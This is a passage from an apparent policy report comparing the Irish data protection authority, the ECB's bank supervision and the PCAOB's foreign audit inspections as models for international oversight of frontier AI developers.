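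The authority told its government that the Commission had 270 staff and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone, while its own 280 staff and €29.4 million had to cover all its work. That work includes cases about home security cameras and misdirected letters, and 16,160 new cases arrived in 2025. The authority still recorded 352 supervisory engagements with technology companies that year, 200 of which it started itself. Officials who deal with the same companies that often should learn things that an occasional inspector would miss.

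The TikTok case suggests how much a lead authority can still miss. TikTok told the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China and that staff there only viewed it remotely. In April 2025, after the Irish authority had sent its draft decision to the other authorities, the company disclosed that some data had been on Chinese servers. The Irish authority fined TikTok over the remote access that month, opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November. Inspecting the servers during the first inquiry might have made the second one unnecessary. But it would have required engineers who knew where to look, and even many meetings with a company don't provide that expertise.

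### What the other authorities can change

Objections from the other authorities to Irish drafts have often led to tougher decisions. The WhatsApp case began in late 2018 as an inquiry into what the company told its users, according to De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*. The Irish draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. After the board intervened in 2021, the fine was €225 million. In December 2022, in three cases against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the board told the Irish authority to investigate how the companies used sensitive data. Including the Meta transfer case, at least five decisions in three years raised a fine, added one or widened an investigation.

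Regulators reached consensus on the 2025 TikTok fine. The Irish authority may now draft its decisions with likely objections in mind. If so, the board has more influence than the number of its rulings suggests.

The Irish authority challenged the orders of December 2022 in court, arguing that the board cannot require a lead authority to broaden its investigation. It lost in January 2025. In *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that an objection can concern the scope of an investigation, so the board can order the lead authority to investigate further and produce a new draft. Without this power, a lead authority could keep an awkward question from the board by not investigating it.

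An authority that does not want to wait for the lead authority has fewer options. In June 2021 the Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Facebook and the Belgian authority, that an authority other than the lead can take a company to court in its own country only in the exceptional situations that the GDPR allows. Article 66 is the most useful of these exceptions. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, used it in July 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertisements without their consent. Norway has only about 1 per cent of the population of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but in October, less than four months after the ban, the board granted its request and ordered the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole area.

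On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice held that WhatsApp can challenge the board's decision directly, and it sent the case back to the General Court to rule on the substance (Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026)). LexisNexis expects the ruling to allow similar appeals by Meta and TikTok to proceed (*EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026)). A board that can add a billion euros to a fine should have to defend its reasoning before judges. But a company can now fight the board in Luxembourg and the Irish authority in Dublin over what is in effect one decision, and this is unlikely to speed up payment of fines.

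### Twenty-seven publics and one parliament

The Irish government appoints the data protection commissioners, and the Irish parliament approves their budget. Ireland has a little over 1 per cent of the EU's population, so if Irish taxpayers pay for another investigator of TikTok, almost everyone who benefits lives elsewhere. This is the spillover in Oates's calculation, and it implies that a home state will spend too little on oversight even if nobody in its government wants to protect the companies.

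Ireland has reasons to protect these companies, because they are large employers and taxpayers. The authority argued in its budget request that its international reputation builds "confidence in Ireland's regulatory environment". That is a respectable argument for strong enforcement, but it concerns Ireland's interests, presumably because an Irish finance ministry has to weigh those first.

However, the fines go to the Irish treasury. If the companies paid them all, they would be enough to cover the authority's budget at its present level for about 150 years.

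A Portuguese user has only indirect ways to reach anyone who can change an Irish decision. Her parliament can ask the Portuguese authority why it did not object to a draft. That authority casts one of 27 national votes on the board, but EU law requires it to be independent, so neither her parliament nor her government can tell it how to vote. Nobody she elects can summon the Irish commissioners or cut their budget. The commissioners did meet members of the French National Assembly in Brussels in 2025 to help with a report on TikTok. In Bovens's terms, they gave an explanation without having a duty to do so, and the French members could impose no consequences.

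Irish judges also make decisions for users across Europe. The authority's TikTok decision of April 2025 ordered the company to suspend transfers of user data to China unless it complied within six months. TikTok told the High Court that it would have to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. The authority replied that continued transfers put users' fundamental rights at risk. In November 2025 the judge put the order on hold until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told its European users more about the transfers. The authority appealed, and the High Court has since asked it to reassess the suspension, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*. The High Court may well have balanced these interests correctly, but a user in Warsaw had the same stake in the decision as one in Cork and could not vote for the legislature that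 sets the court's powers.

### Deadlines from 2027

The EU adopted a procedural regulation in November 2025 to deal with the delays. It applies only to cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson, *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*), so the existing backlog stays under the old rules.

The lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate, plus up to 12 more in complex cases. Simple cases have a 12-month limit. Every authority must use the same test for whether a complaint is admissible, and complainants gain clearer rights to give their views before a decision goes against them. If the company has already stopped the alleged violation, an authority can close the case early, but the complainant can object (Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*).

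Critics doubt that this will end the delays. noyb, the Vienna campaign group that Schrems founded, warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too long and that the new procedures were so complicated they could slow cases down. Past cases suggest that noyb is partly right. The 22 months Ireland took to draft its Meta decision would fall within the extended limit of 27 months, but the six-year investigation of Google would exceed it, as would a 2018 complaint that still had no final decision at the end of 2025.

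The deadlines also do not affect the appeals or provide more investigators. The Irish authority warned that the harmonised complaint rules, together with new EU laws on AI and political advertising, would greatly increase its workload.

### If home authorities led on AI

If home authorities were the main supervisors of frontier developers, several parts of the Irish experience would recur. People in Australia or Portugal would depend on an American overseer to decide when to begin an investigation, on Congress to decide how many people worked on it, and on American judges, who could suspend the overseer's orders.

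They would also lack the protections that Europeans have against a slow or lenient authority in Dublin. EU states share one data protection law, a board that can overrule the lead authority and a court above both. The United States and Australia share none of these. If an American Secretary of Commerce decided that a model was safe enough, foreign regulators could not overturn the decision by a vote. Unlike the wider world, the EU can also take supervision of the largest companies away from national authorities altogether, as it did with its biggest banks.

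A home authority would still have the best access to the developer, but speed would matter more than it does for personal data. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into how X used Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. It was still gathering information at the end of the year, and by then xAI, the developer, had released a new generation of Grok. A late ruling on training data can still be useful because the company may use the same data again, but a ruling on whether a model was safe to release would come too late if it took that long.

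Host authorities would therefore gain more from helping to decide whether an investigation opens than from voting on the finished draft. An agreement could, for instance, let any five of them require the home authority to open an investigation and report its first findings within 60 days. Until it did, each host authority could restrict the model in its own market, much as Norway did with Meta's advertising.

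## The European Central Bank as supervisor of large banks

Until 2014, EU countries supervised banks much as they still supervise the use of personal data. Each bank's home authority took the lead, and other countries had to rely on its judgment. In November 2014, the euro-area states transferred supervision of their largest banks to the European Central Bank (ECB), which had until then mainly set interest rates. National authorities still supervise the smaller banks and help the ECB examine the large ones. This system, the **Single Supervisory Mechanism**, covers 21 countries.

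### Why governments gave up their largest banks

Before the financial crisis of 2008, national supervisors were often lenient with their countries' biggest banks and told foreign colleagues little about them. When the crisis came, governments borrowed heavily to save the banks. Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008 and needed an international rescue two years later. Other European states supplied part of the money, so taxpayers in Germany and Finland shared the risks of lax supervision in Dublin. These shared risks were an enormous spillover of the kind in Oates's calculation.

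In June 2012 Spain asked for up to €100 billion to support its banks. Euro-area leaders agreed the same month that their joint rescue fund could put money directly into troubled banks, but only once a common supervisor existed. The countries likely to pay wanted a supervisor they trusted to examine the banks' accounts first, and those likely to need the money gave up some control to get it.

Since Maastricht, the EU treaties had allowed member states to give the ECB specific tasks in bank supervision by a unanimous vote. The governments used that clause in 2013, so they didn't need a new treaty.

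Before it took over supervision, the ECB checked 130 banks together with national authorities and found that 25 of them were short of capital, by about €25 billion in total. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The result suggests that some national authorities had been too lenient, although the ECB also applied a tougher common test.

The large banks now look much safer on this measure. In its annual report on supervision, the ECB (2026) reports that their core capital was 16.0 per cent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2024, up from 11.1 per cent at the end of 2013. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. The ECB's supervision doesn't explain the whole increase, because international capital rules also became stricter in those years.

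### Which banks count as significant

The ECB directly supervises banks that the law calls significant. A bank needs to meet only one of these tests.

| Ground | Test |
|---|---|
| Size | Total assets above €30 billion |
| National importance | Assets above 20 per cent of the country's GDP and at least €5 billion, or a national authority's finding that the ECB confirms |
| Cross-border business | Assets above €5 billion, with more than a fifth of assets or liabilities in other participating countries |
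| Public rescue | The bank has requested or received money from the euro area's rescue fund |
| National rank | One of the three most significant banks in its country |
| Takeover | The ECB decides to supervise a smaller bank itself to keep standards consistent |

The ECB supervises 112 banks, according to its *List of supervised banks*. In late 2025, national authorities supervised another 1,828, more than three-quarters of them in Germany and Austria. Those 1,828 banks held only about 15 per cent of all bank assets. The ECB therefore oversees most bank assets by supervising about 6 per cent of the banks.

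If size were the only criterion, some small countries would have no bank under central supervision. The ECB's statistics for the third quarter of 2025 show 16 significant banks with less than €30 billion in assets (ECB, 2025). Banks also move between the lists. The ECB's *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update* (2026) records that the CREDITAS group came under direct supervision in June 2026 after buying control of MeDirect, a bank in Malta and Belgium.

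National authorities supervise the smaller banks day to day, while the ECB sets the framework and monitors how they apply it (The Brussels Times, *New ECB supervision head appointed amid shifting focus on smaller banks*). The ECB spent about €16 million on this oversight in 2025, before shared costs, or less than €9,000 per bank, compared with about €3 million for each significant bank.

### Joint supervisory teams

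A **joint supervisory team** monitors each significant bank throughout the year. An ECB official, usually from a different country than the bank, leads the team and rotates out after a few years. Both practices are meant to limit regulatory capture. Much of the staff comes from the national authorities of the countries where the bank operates, and these examiners bring knowledge of local law, language and business that the ECB would struggle to build alone.

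The arrangement also weakens the division between home and host authorities, which caused so much trouble in data protection. Claudia Buch, the head of ECB supervision, told a European Parliament hearing on 1 December 2026 that the system hardly distinguishes between the two, because every national authority sits on the board, shares the information and takes part in the decision (Teleborsa's *Buch (BCE) su UniCredit* (2026)). Portugal's bank supervisor, for example, can argue about a French bank long before anyone drafts a ruling.

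Other inspectors visit the banks for weeks at a time. In 2025 the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections, including 22 on computer systems and 40 on lending. It also launched 77 investigations of the mathematical models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Together, these produced almost 63 per cent of the corrective measures that supervisors issued to the large banks that year. The average model investigation found 16 problems, nearly half of them severe.

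Banks requested more than 90 per cent of the model investigations because they need the ECB's permission to change an important model. This requirement gives them a reason to open their records promptly, and an AI developer that needed approval for a release would have the same reason.

The ECB sets its own supervisory budget and recovers the cost through fees on banks. It charged them €690 million for 2025, of which the significant banks paid about €659 million, or nearly €6 million each on average. The fees equalled 0.16 per cent of the supervised banks' administrative expenses and depreciation. Ireland's data protection authority, by contrast, has to ask a finance ministry for every extra investigator.

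### One bank's year

Suppose an Austrian bank has €60 billion in risk-weighted assets. Shortly before the year begins, its joint team sends it a plan of the reviews and visits it must take part in. In spring, inspectors examine its computer security and find that the bank couldn't restore its payment system quickly after an attack, and that its directors never asked about this.

The team adds the finding to its yearly review, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. In this review, the team scores the bank from 1 (best) to 4 on its business model, management, and risks to capital and liquidity. It doesn't examine every element in full each year. Since 2023, teams have been able to spread the work over several years and concentrate on whatever worries them most.

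The review determines how much capital the bank must hold beyond the legal minimum of 8 per cent. Using the averages for the 2025 review from the ECB (2025) and its annual report, the total looks like this:

$$15.6\% = 8\% + 2.1\% + 4.4\% + 1.1\%.$$

The 2.1 per cent is a binding addition that reflects the bank's own weaknesses. The 4.4 per cent, found by subtracting the other figures from the total, consists of buffers that apply under general rules. The last 1.1 per cent is guidance on how much the bank should keep for a severe downturn, and the ECB doesn't strictly require it.

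If the team thinks the bank's poor controls justify raising the binding addition from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent, the bank needs another €180 million in capital, which its shareholders and directors will notice.

The bank can comment on the draft before it goes for approval to the ECB's Supervisory Board, which includes the national authorities and ECB representatives. The approved draft then goes to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, and becomes a decision unless the Council objects within ten working days. In 2025 the ECB finished these reviews in October. The new capital requirement usually applies from January. The bank uploads evidence that it has fixed its payment system, and if it keeps missing deadlines, the ECB can impose daily penalties until it complies.

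Bentzien reports in *EZB* that reviews in 2026 covered 108 banks. Of these, 86 per cent kept the same overall score, and 78 banks received new corrective measures, about half as many as a year earlier. Yet 92 per cent still had weaknesses in cybersecurity, the management of suppliers or the control of computer risks. The decline may come from a recent reform that reserves the yearly decision for serious problems and handles small ones separately. It could also mean that supervisors have become less demanding. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the findings on individual banks are mostly secret.

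### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, criticised the ECB's staffing in 2016. It thought the ECB had started with too few supervisors and relied too heavily on national authorities, particularly for on-site inspections, few of which ECB staff led. The auditors also complained that the ECB had refused to give them documents they needed. The two institutions did not sign an agreement on access until 2019.

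A second report, in 2023, looked at how the ECB dealt with bad loans. Some national authorities had not supplied all the staff they had promised. The auditors also found that the ECB was too slow to use tougher measures when weaknesses persisted and did not raise capital requirements enough for the riskiest banks. This is worrying for such a well-funded supervisor, because it suggests that the ECB had more trouble making banks fix problems than finding them.

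The ECB accepted most of the auditors' recommendations. It has since introduced clearer steps for escalating problems, though it attributes that reform to a separate review by outside experts. In 2025 it finished replacing some consultants with its own staff for inspections and model investigations, but consultants still cost it €37 million that year.

Even a strict supervisor can miss what lies outside its mandate. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a large Latvian bank under direct ECB supervision, of large-scale money laundering. Customers withdrew their money, and less than two weeks later the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The ECB had a team supervising ABLV, but Latvia was responsible for policing money laundering.

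The ECB also takes precautions when staff leave for the banks. In 2025 it temporarily barred one departing official from taking a new job. In six other cases it moved staff to different work or cut their access to information before they left. Given the pay gap that worries Wills, an AI overseer would probably need to apply such rules far more often.

### Who can question the supervisors

Parliament only had to be consulted on the law that created the new supervisor, but it had a vote on a companion law about the European Banking Authority. It held up the package in 2013 until the ECB agreed to give Parliament better access. As a result, an unusually large number of people can question the supervisor.

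| Forum | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Approve or reject a proposed chair; hold hearings; send written questions | Cannot choose the candidate, cut the budget or change a decision |
| Leaders of Parliament's economic committee | Question the chair in confidence | Cannot tell voters what they hear |
| National parliaments | Comment on the annual report, send questions and invite the chair or a board member | Cannot impose consequences |
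| Finance ministers | Question the chair | Cannot give instructions |
| Administrative Board of Review | Re-examine a decision at the request of those it affects | Can only give an opinion |
| EU courts | Annul a decision | Hear mainly from banks |

Parliament can veto the ECB's choice of chair, but this power is limited. In 2023 leading members of Parliament's economic committee preferred Margarita Delgado of the Bank of Spain, but the ECB proposed Buch, then at Germany's central bank, and Parliament approved her. The Council of member states can remove a chair for serious misconduct, but not because voters think the chair is too lenient, and it can act only if the ECB proposes the removal and Parliament agrees.

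In 2025 Buch attended three regular public hearings and answered six written questions, a modest amount of questioning for the supervisor of most of the euro area's banking system. At the December 2026 hearing, members asked about the Italian bank UniCredit's interest in Germany's Commerzbank, and whether large groups in trouble might sacrifice their subsidiaries in small countries. Buch said she does not comment on individual banks. Members did learn that the ECB is checking banks' defences against AI-assisted attacks and will publish the overall results. *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken* (Canepa and Lauer, 2026) reports that the ECB will also share good practices with the banks.

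*Contesting the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision* (Maricut-Akbik, 2020) examines several years of letters between members of Parliament and the ECB. The ECB normally answered but seldom changed course. Secrecy rules gave it a reason to withhold details, and members often asked about things outside its powers.

Parliament has occasionally had more success with general policy. In 2017 the ECB proposed strict expectations about how much money banks should set aside for bad loans. Leading members of Parliament objected that the ECB was making law, and Parliament's lawyers largely agreed. The ECB's final version, in March 2018, made clear that the expectations did not bind banks and that supervisors would judge each case. This was accountability in a full sense, because Parliament objected and the ECB changed its conduct. But the critics wanted gentler treatment of banks, which shows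 that an elected forum will not always want stricter supervision. Italian politicians, whose country had many bad loans, were prominent among the critics.

The ECB's internal review board is more useful to banks than to the public. From 2014 to 2025 it issued 44 opinions. It supported the original decision in 24 cases, proposed changing or cancelling it in 12, and found the other eight requests inadmissible. Since 2023 it hasn't proposed a different outcome. Banks can also go to the EU courts, and they sometimes win. In 2018 several French banks persuaded the General Court to annul ECB decisions on how to count deposits that they had to pass on to a state institution.

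Because the ECB is independent, Parliament has less leverage over it than over the AI Office, whose budget Parliament helps to set. The ECB collects its own fees, and the EU treaties forbid governments and EU institutions to instruct it. The fees protect the ECB from underfunding by a finance ministry, but they also take away one of elected politicians' best ways to get its attention.

### Two rulings in 2019

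Landeskreditbank, a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, had assets above the €30 billion threshold for direct ECB supervision, but its business was very safe. It argued that German supervision was good enough and that the ECB should not supervise it directly. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in May 2019. A bank above the threshold can avoid direct ECB supervision only if national supervision would achieve the law's aims better, and Landeskreditbank hadn't shown this. The judges also treated the ECB as having exclusive authority over the main tasks of supervision. On this view, national authorities help to carry out an ECB task when they supervise small banks.

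The ruling makes the boundary hard to evade, because a company can't argue case by case that its own regulator is adequate. It also reverses the usual test of subsidiarity, because the bank has to show that national supervision would work better. Legislators can still move the boundary. Landeskreditbank left ECB supervision in June 2019, a few weeks after the judgment, when an EU law exempting several German development banks from the ordinary banking rules took effect.

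Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the wider system in July 2019, after a group of German citizens complained that it violated their right to democratic self-government. Under the German constitution, public power must derive from the voters, normally through a parliament that can control the government and a government that can instruct officials. The ECB and national supervisors are independent, so they fall outside this control. The judges said that this independence lowers democratic legitimacy and needs special justification.

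The judges accepted it because EU law partly compensates for it. Courts can review the ECB's decisions, and the ECB must account for its work to the European Parliament, the Council and national parliaments. The judges also stressed that member states had given the ECB only specific tasks. As they read the law, national authorities still supervise the smaller banks in their own right, which is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's view. The difference has had little practical effect so far, but it could matter if the ECB took over supervision of a small German bank against Germany's wishes.

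The German reasoning is sensible, but it relies heavily on the mere existence of procedures. A national parliament's right to ask questions compensates for very little if members rarely use it or can't learn anything about a particular bank. An AI overseer with similar independence would need some evidence that its hearings work.

### Joint teams for AI developers

Dividing supervision by company size would suit frontier AI even better than banking. The ECB needs more than a hundred teams to supervise large banks, while a dozen teams could cover nearly all frontier developers. National authorities could keep checking the many companies that build products on frontier models, much as they do under the AI Act.

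Joint teams could also ease the shortage of examiners. Countries could lend staff for three years to a team that follows one developer, under a leader from outside the developer's home country. The staff would return home knowing how the company works. A former member of an OpenAI team could have told the Australian committee which of the company's files to ask about, although secrecy rules would limit what they could reveal.

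Funding should be the easiest part of the ECB's model to copy. If 12 developers each paid the average fee for a significant bank, the overseer would have about €70 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend billions on training models. Experienced staff would still be scarce. In 2014 the ECB could draw on national authorities that had trained bank examiners for decades, whereas AI safety institutes have existed only since 2023.

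The capital requirement would be harder to replace in AI oversight. Supervisors from many countries have agreed on common capital rules since 1988, so the ECB can respond to a moderate weakness by asking for another 0.3 percentage points of capital. The bank stays open, the cost is roughly proportionate to the problem, and a judge can compare the demand with what other banks face. AI oversight has no comparable unit. An overseer could limit how a developer uses its agents internally, require more monitoring or delay a release by a month, but nobody has agreed on how much of any of these a given danger justifies. The overseer's officials would therefore need more discretion than bank supervisors, which would make it harder to satisfy the German judges' demand for limited tasks and effective review.

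The ECB also has a legal advantage that few AI overseers could match, because most of its banks have their headquarters in the countries that created it. The 14 subsidiaries of non-EU banks hold only about 7 per cent of the assets it supervises. After Brexit, the ECB had to make sure these subsidiaries were not empty shells run from London or New York. From January 2027, EU law will generally require foreign banking groups to have a physical presence in the EU if they take deposits or lend there.

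Europe could similarly make large AI developers keep knowledgeable staff, safety records and secure access to their models within the EU. The AI Office could then question those staff and visit their offices, if the law also gave it the power to do so when supervising models. But the engineers and the most important decisions would remain in California, and some developers might choose to release their best models elsewhere.

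A larger system could start with a few willing countries and grow. Bulgaria placed its banks under ECB supervision in October 2020, more than five years before it adopted the euro. The ECB sent instructions to Bulgaria's central bank, which turned them into national decisions, and Bulgarian examiners joined the joint teams. Bulgaria had a strong reason to accept this arrangement, since it wanted to adopt the euro. Denmark and Sweden, which have kept their own currencies, have stayed out.

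The United States would also need a reason to let a joint team examine its developers. Nobody is offering it anything like the rescue money of 2012, and it would worry about foreign examiners learning secrets that matter to its security. The other countries could offer to accept the joint team's findings instead of running their own examinations, and American developers might then lobby Washington to agree.

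## The American audit regulator that inspects firms abroad

The United States has sent inspectors into private accounting firms abroad since 2005, though it would hesitate to let foreign examiners into its own AI developers. The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies with securities on American markets. By the end of 2024, they had inspected firms in 58 jurisdictions outside the United States, according to a PCAOB list.

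An auditor checks a company's accounts and tells investors whether the accounts are reliable. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing a client. American auditors mostly policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Act put the board under the control of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

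A firm based anywhere in the world must register with the PCAOB if it audits such a company or does a substantial part of the audit. MY-CPE, a training company, counts 1,444 registered firms, 798 of them outside the United States. Many of these firms currently do no audits that the PCAOB would inspect. Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients. It inspects smaller ones at least once every three years. Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that the PCAOB inspected 143 firms and reviewed parts of 780 company audits in 2025.

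### How an inspection abroad works

The PCAOB often first makes an agreement with the local audit regulator, because local secrecy or privacy laws might otherwise stop a firm from showing its files. It says it has agreements in 30 jurisdictions. Its agreement with France provides for joint inspections, exchange of confidential information and data protection, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Strikes Inspection Deal with French Auditing Firm Regulator*. The PCAOB has also inspected firms in Brazil, India and Nigeria without an agreement.

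American inspectors then work alone, coordinate with the local regulator, or inspect the firm jointly with it. In a joint inspection, the PCAOB can rely on the local regulator's work as far as it thinks appropriate, according to the PCAOB's *Inspections of Non-U.S. Firms*. Joint inspections resemble the work of the ECB's joint teams, except that the PCAOB alone decides what goes into its report.

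The inspectors select a few audits, usually ones where a serious mistake is more likely, and concentrate on the difficult parts. They interview the staff and read the auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and how, to judge whether it had enough evidence for its opinion. In April 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, proposed using firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That could let inspectors cover more audits, but it would give firms some influence over where the inspectors look.

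The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it with the board. It can also ask the SEC to review the final findings. The public part of the report describes each seriously deficient audit without naming the client. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay secret for 12 months, and the PCAOB publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In March 2026 the board published such criticisms of one firm (PCAOB, 2026).

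This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but investors may never learn that the problems existed. The public findings do reach people who can act on them. In 2025, the PCAOB spoke with more than 250 chairs of audit committees, which choose and oversee a company's auditor. The chairs described the PCAOB's reports as an important consideration when they judge an audit firm (Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*).

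### China and the threat to end trading

China denied American inspectors full access for more than a decade, arguing that working papers might contain state secrets. Other countries had also kept inspectors out. In 2010 the SEC let the PCAOB postpone its first inspections of 49 firms in 24 jurisdictions where it had not yet worked (SEC, 2010).

In Europe, one obstacle was an American law that stopped the PCAOB from sharing confidential information in return. Congress changed the law in July 2010. Britain, Switzerland, Norway and the Netherlands signed agreements in 2011, but Belgium did not sign until 2021.

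Negotiation didn't work with China. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, the SEC identifies the companies that use those firms, and it must ban trading in the securities of any company it identifies three years in a row.

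The PCAOB made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, which started the three-year clock. Roughly 200 companies faced possible removal from American exchanges, according to Rappler (2023). On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB (2022) had set three conditions for complete access:

- It alone would choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
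- Its staff would see complete working papers and could keep what they needed.
- They could interview everyone involved in an audit.

The PCAOB then tested the agreement by choosing audits of a kind China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post. In December the PCAOB withdrew its determinations. Congress shortened the deadline to two years the same month, so a future refusal would lead to a trading ban sooner.

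The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong. The PCAOB said such rates were common in first inspections anywhere. The findings suggest that investors had been relying on some poorly supported audit opinions, though eight audits, several chosen because they were sensitive, are not enough to judge the average quality of Chinese audits. The two firms audited 40 per cent of the market share of American-listed companies with auditors in China or Hong Kong, and the PCAOB planned to extend its inspections to firms covering 99 per cent by the end of 2023.

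The agreement was still in place in late 2026, though Washington had doubts about it. In February, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October, Logothetis became the first PCAOB head to visit the mainland and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The inspectors had more access than in 2022, when the papers had to be taken to Hong Kong.

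### Which countries have this leverage

The threat probably worked because Chinese companies would have lost more from a ban than American investors would. The investors had many other shares to buy, and the law left the SEC little room to waive the ban after the deadline. A country with a small stock exchange couldn't credibly make the same threat. If Norway excluded a large foreign company, the company would lose little, and Norwegian investors would have to buy its shares elsewhere.

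Market access also gives a regulator no leverage over a company that doesn't need the market. A Chinese company that raises money only in Shanghai never has to use an audit firm that the PCAOB inspects.

The EU's market is large enough for it to make similar demands of AI developers. Smaller countries could act together. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have more than 300 million people between them, many of them wealthy customers. But excluding an AI model would be harder than ending trading in a share, because hospitals and businesses that had built the model into their work would lose it and might not easily replace it. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs.

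An automatic deadline would make the threat more credible. A law could suspend a developer's new releases once its home government had refused inspections for two years, but leave existing models available. Customers would lose much less than under a complete ban.

### Who controls the board

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members to staggered five-year terms. It also approves the budget, most of which comes from a levy on listed companies rather than on the audit firms. American voters elect a president, who nominates SEC commissioners, who appoint the board, which employs the inspectors. That makes four steps of delegation from voters to inspectors, one fewer than there would be from voters to a verifier's employees under the FRONTIER Act.

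Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove board members only for good cause. A small Nevada audit firm and an advocacy group challenged this in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, and in June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The majority assumed that the president could also remove SEC commissioners only for cause. It concluded that these two layers of protection kept the president from properly answering to voters for what the board did. The dissenting justices thought the president had enough control already and that technical regulators need some independence. The Court removed the board members' protection but let the PCAOB continue.

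The SEC has since used this freedom under presidents of both parties. It dismissed the chair in 2021, after Joe Biden took office, and forced out his successor, Erica Williams, in July 2025 under Trump. Elections clearly affect this chain of accountability. As a result, the president may change before anyone acts on an inspector's findings, and that could affect whether anyone does.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million (Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026)). SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said the SEC's oversight checks the PCAOB's considerable power over audit firms and guards against excessive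 burdens.

Enforcement had already fallen in 2025, when the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors, down from 51 the year before, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The decline matters abroad because Williams had pursued foreign auditors much more often than other chairs had. In Cornerstone Research's figures, foreign auditors accounted for 66 of the 134 audit cases during her tenure, or 49 per cent, compared with 21 per cent at other times.

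By late 2026 the PCAOB was still inspecting firms, but its future role in enforcement was uncertain. The SEC was hiring staff for its own group to pursue auditors (Mondaq, *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*). In November the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, one of them for international cases (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

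People in the inspected countries have no say in any of this. Their regulator may join an inspection, but it can't vote on the report or on who runs the PCAOB. Ellis (2026), writing for Canadian accountants in August, called the PCAOB "defanged" as it gave Deloitte's Canadian firm an excellent review. A Canadian investor who disliked the change in Washington could only ask Canada's own regulator to inspect more closely. That regulator has the skills to do so, but most countries have no comparable group of examiners for frontier AI.

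### Whether inspections improve audits

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors and some in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. He found no such differences before the inspection programme began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused them.

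Simon Fung, K. K. Raman and Xindong Zhu (2017) found that inspected firms' audits also improved for clients with no American listing. American inspections can therefore help investors whom the PCAOB has no duty to protect. These studies rely on indirect signs of quality, such as unusual accounting adjustments, because nobody can directly observe how many errors an audit missed. This evidence is still better than any available about AI evaluators.

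The PCAOB's own figures are harder to interpret. They give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The large audit firms are separate national firms within global networks such as Deloitte or KPMG.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the networks, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
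| Non-US firms in the networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

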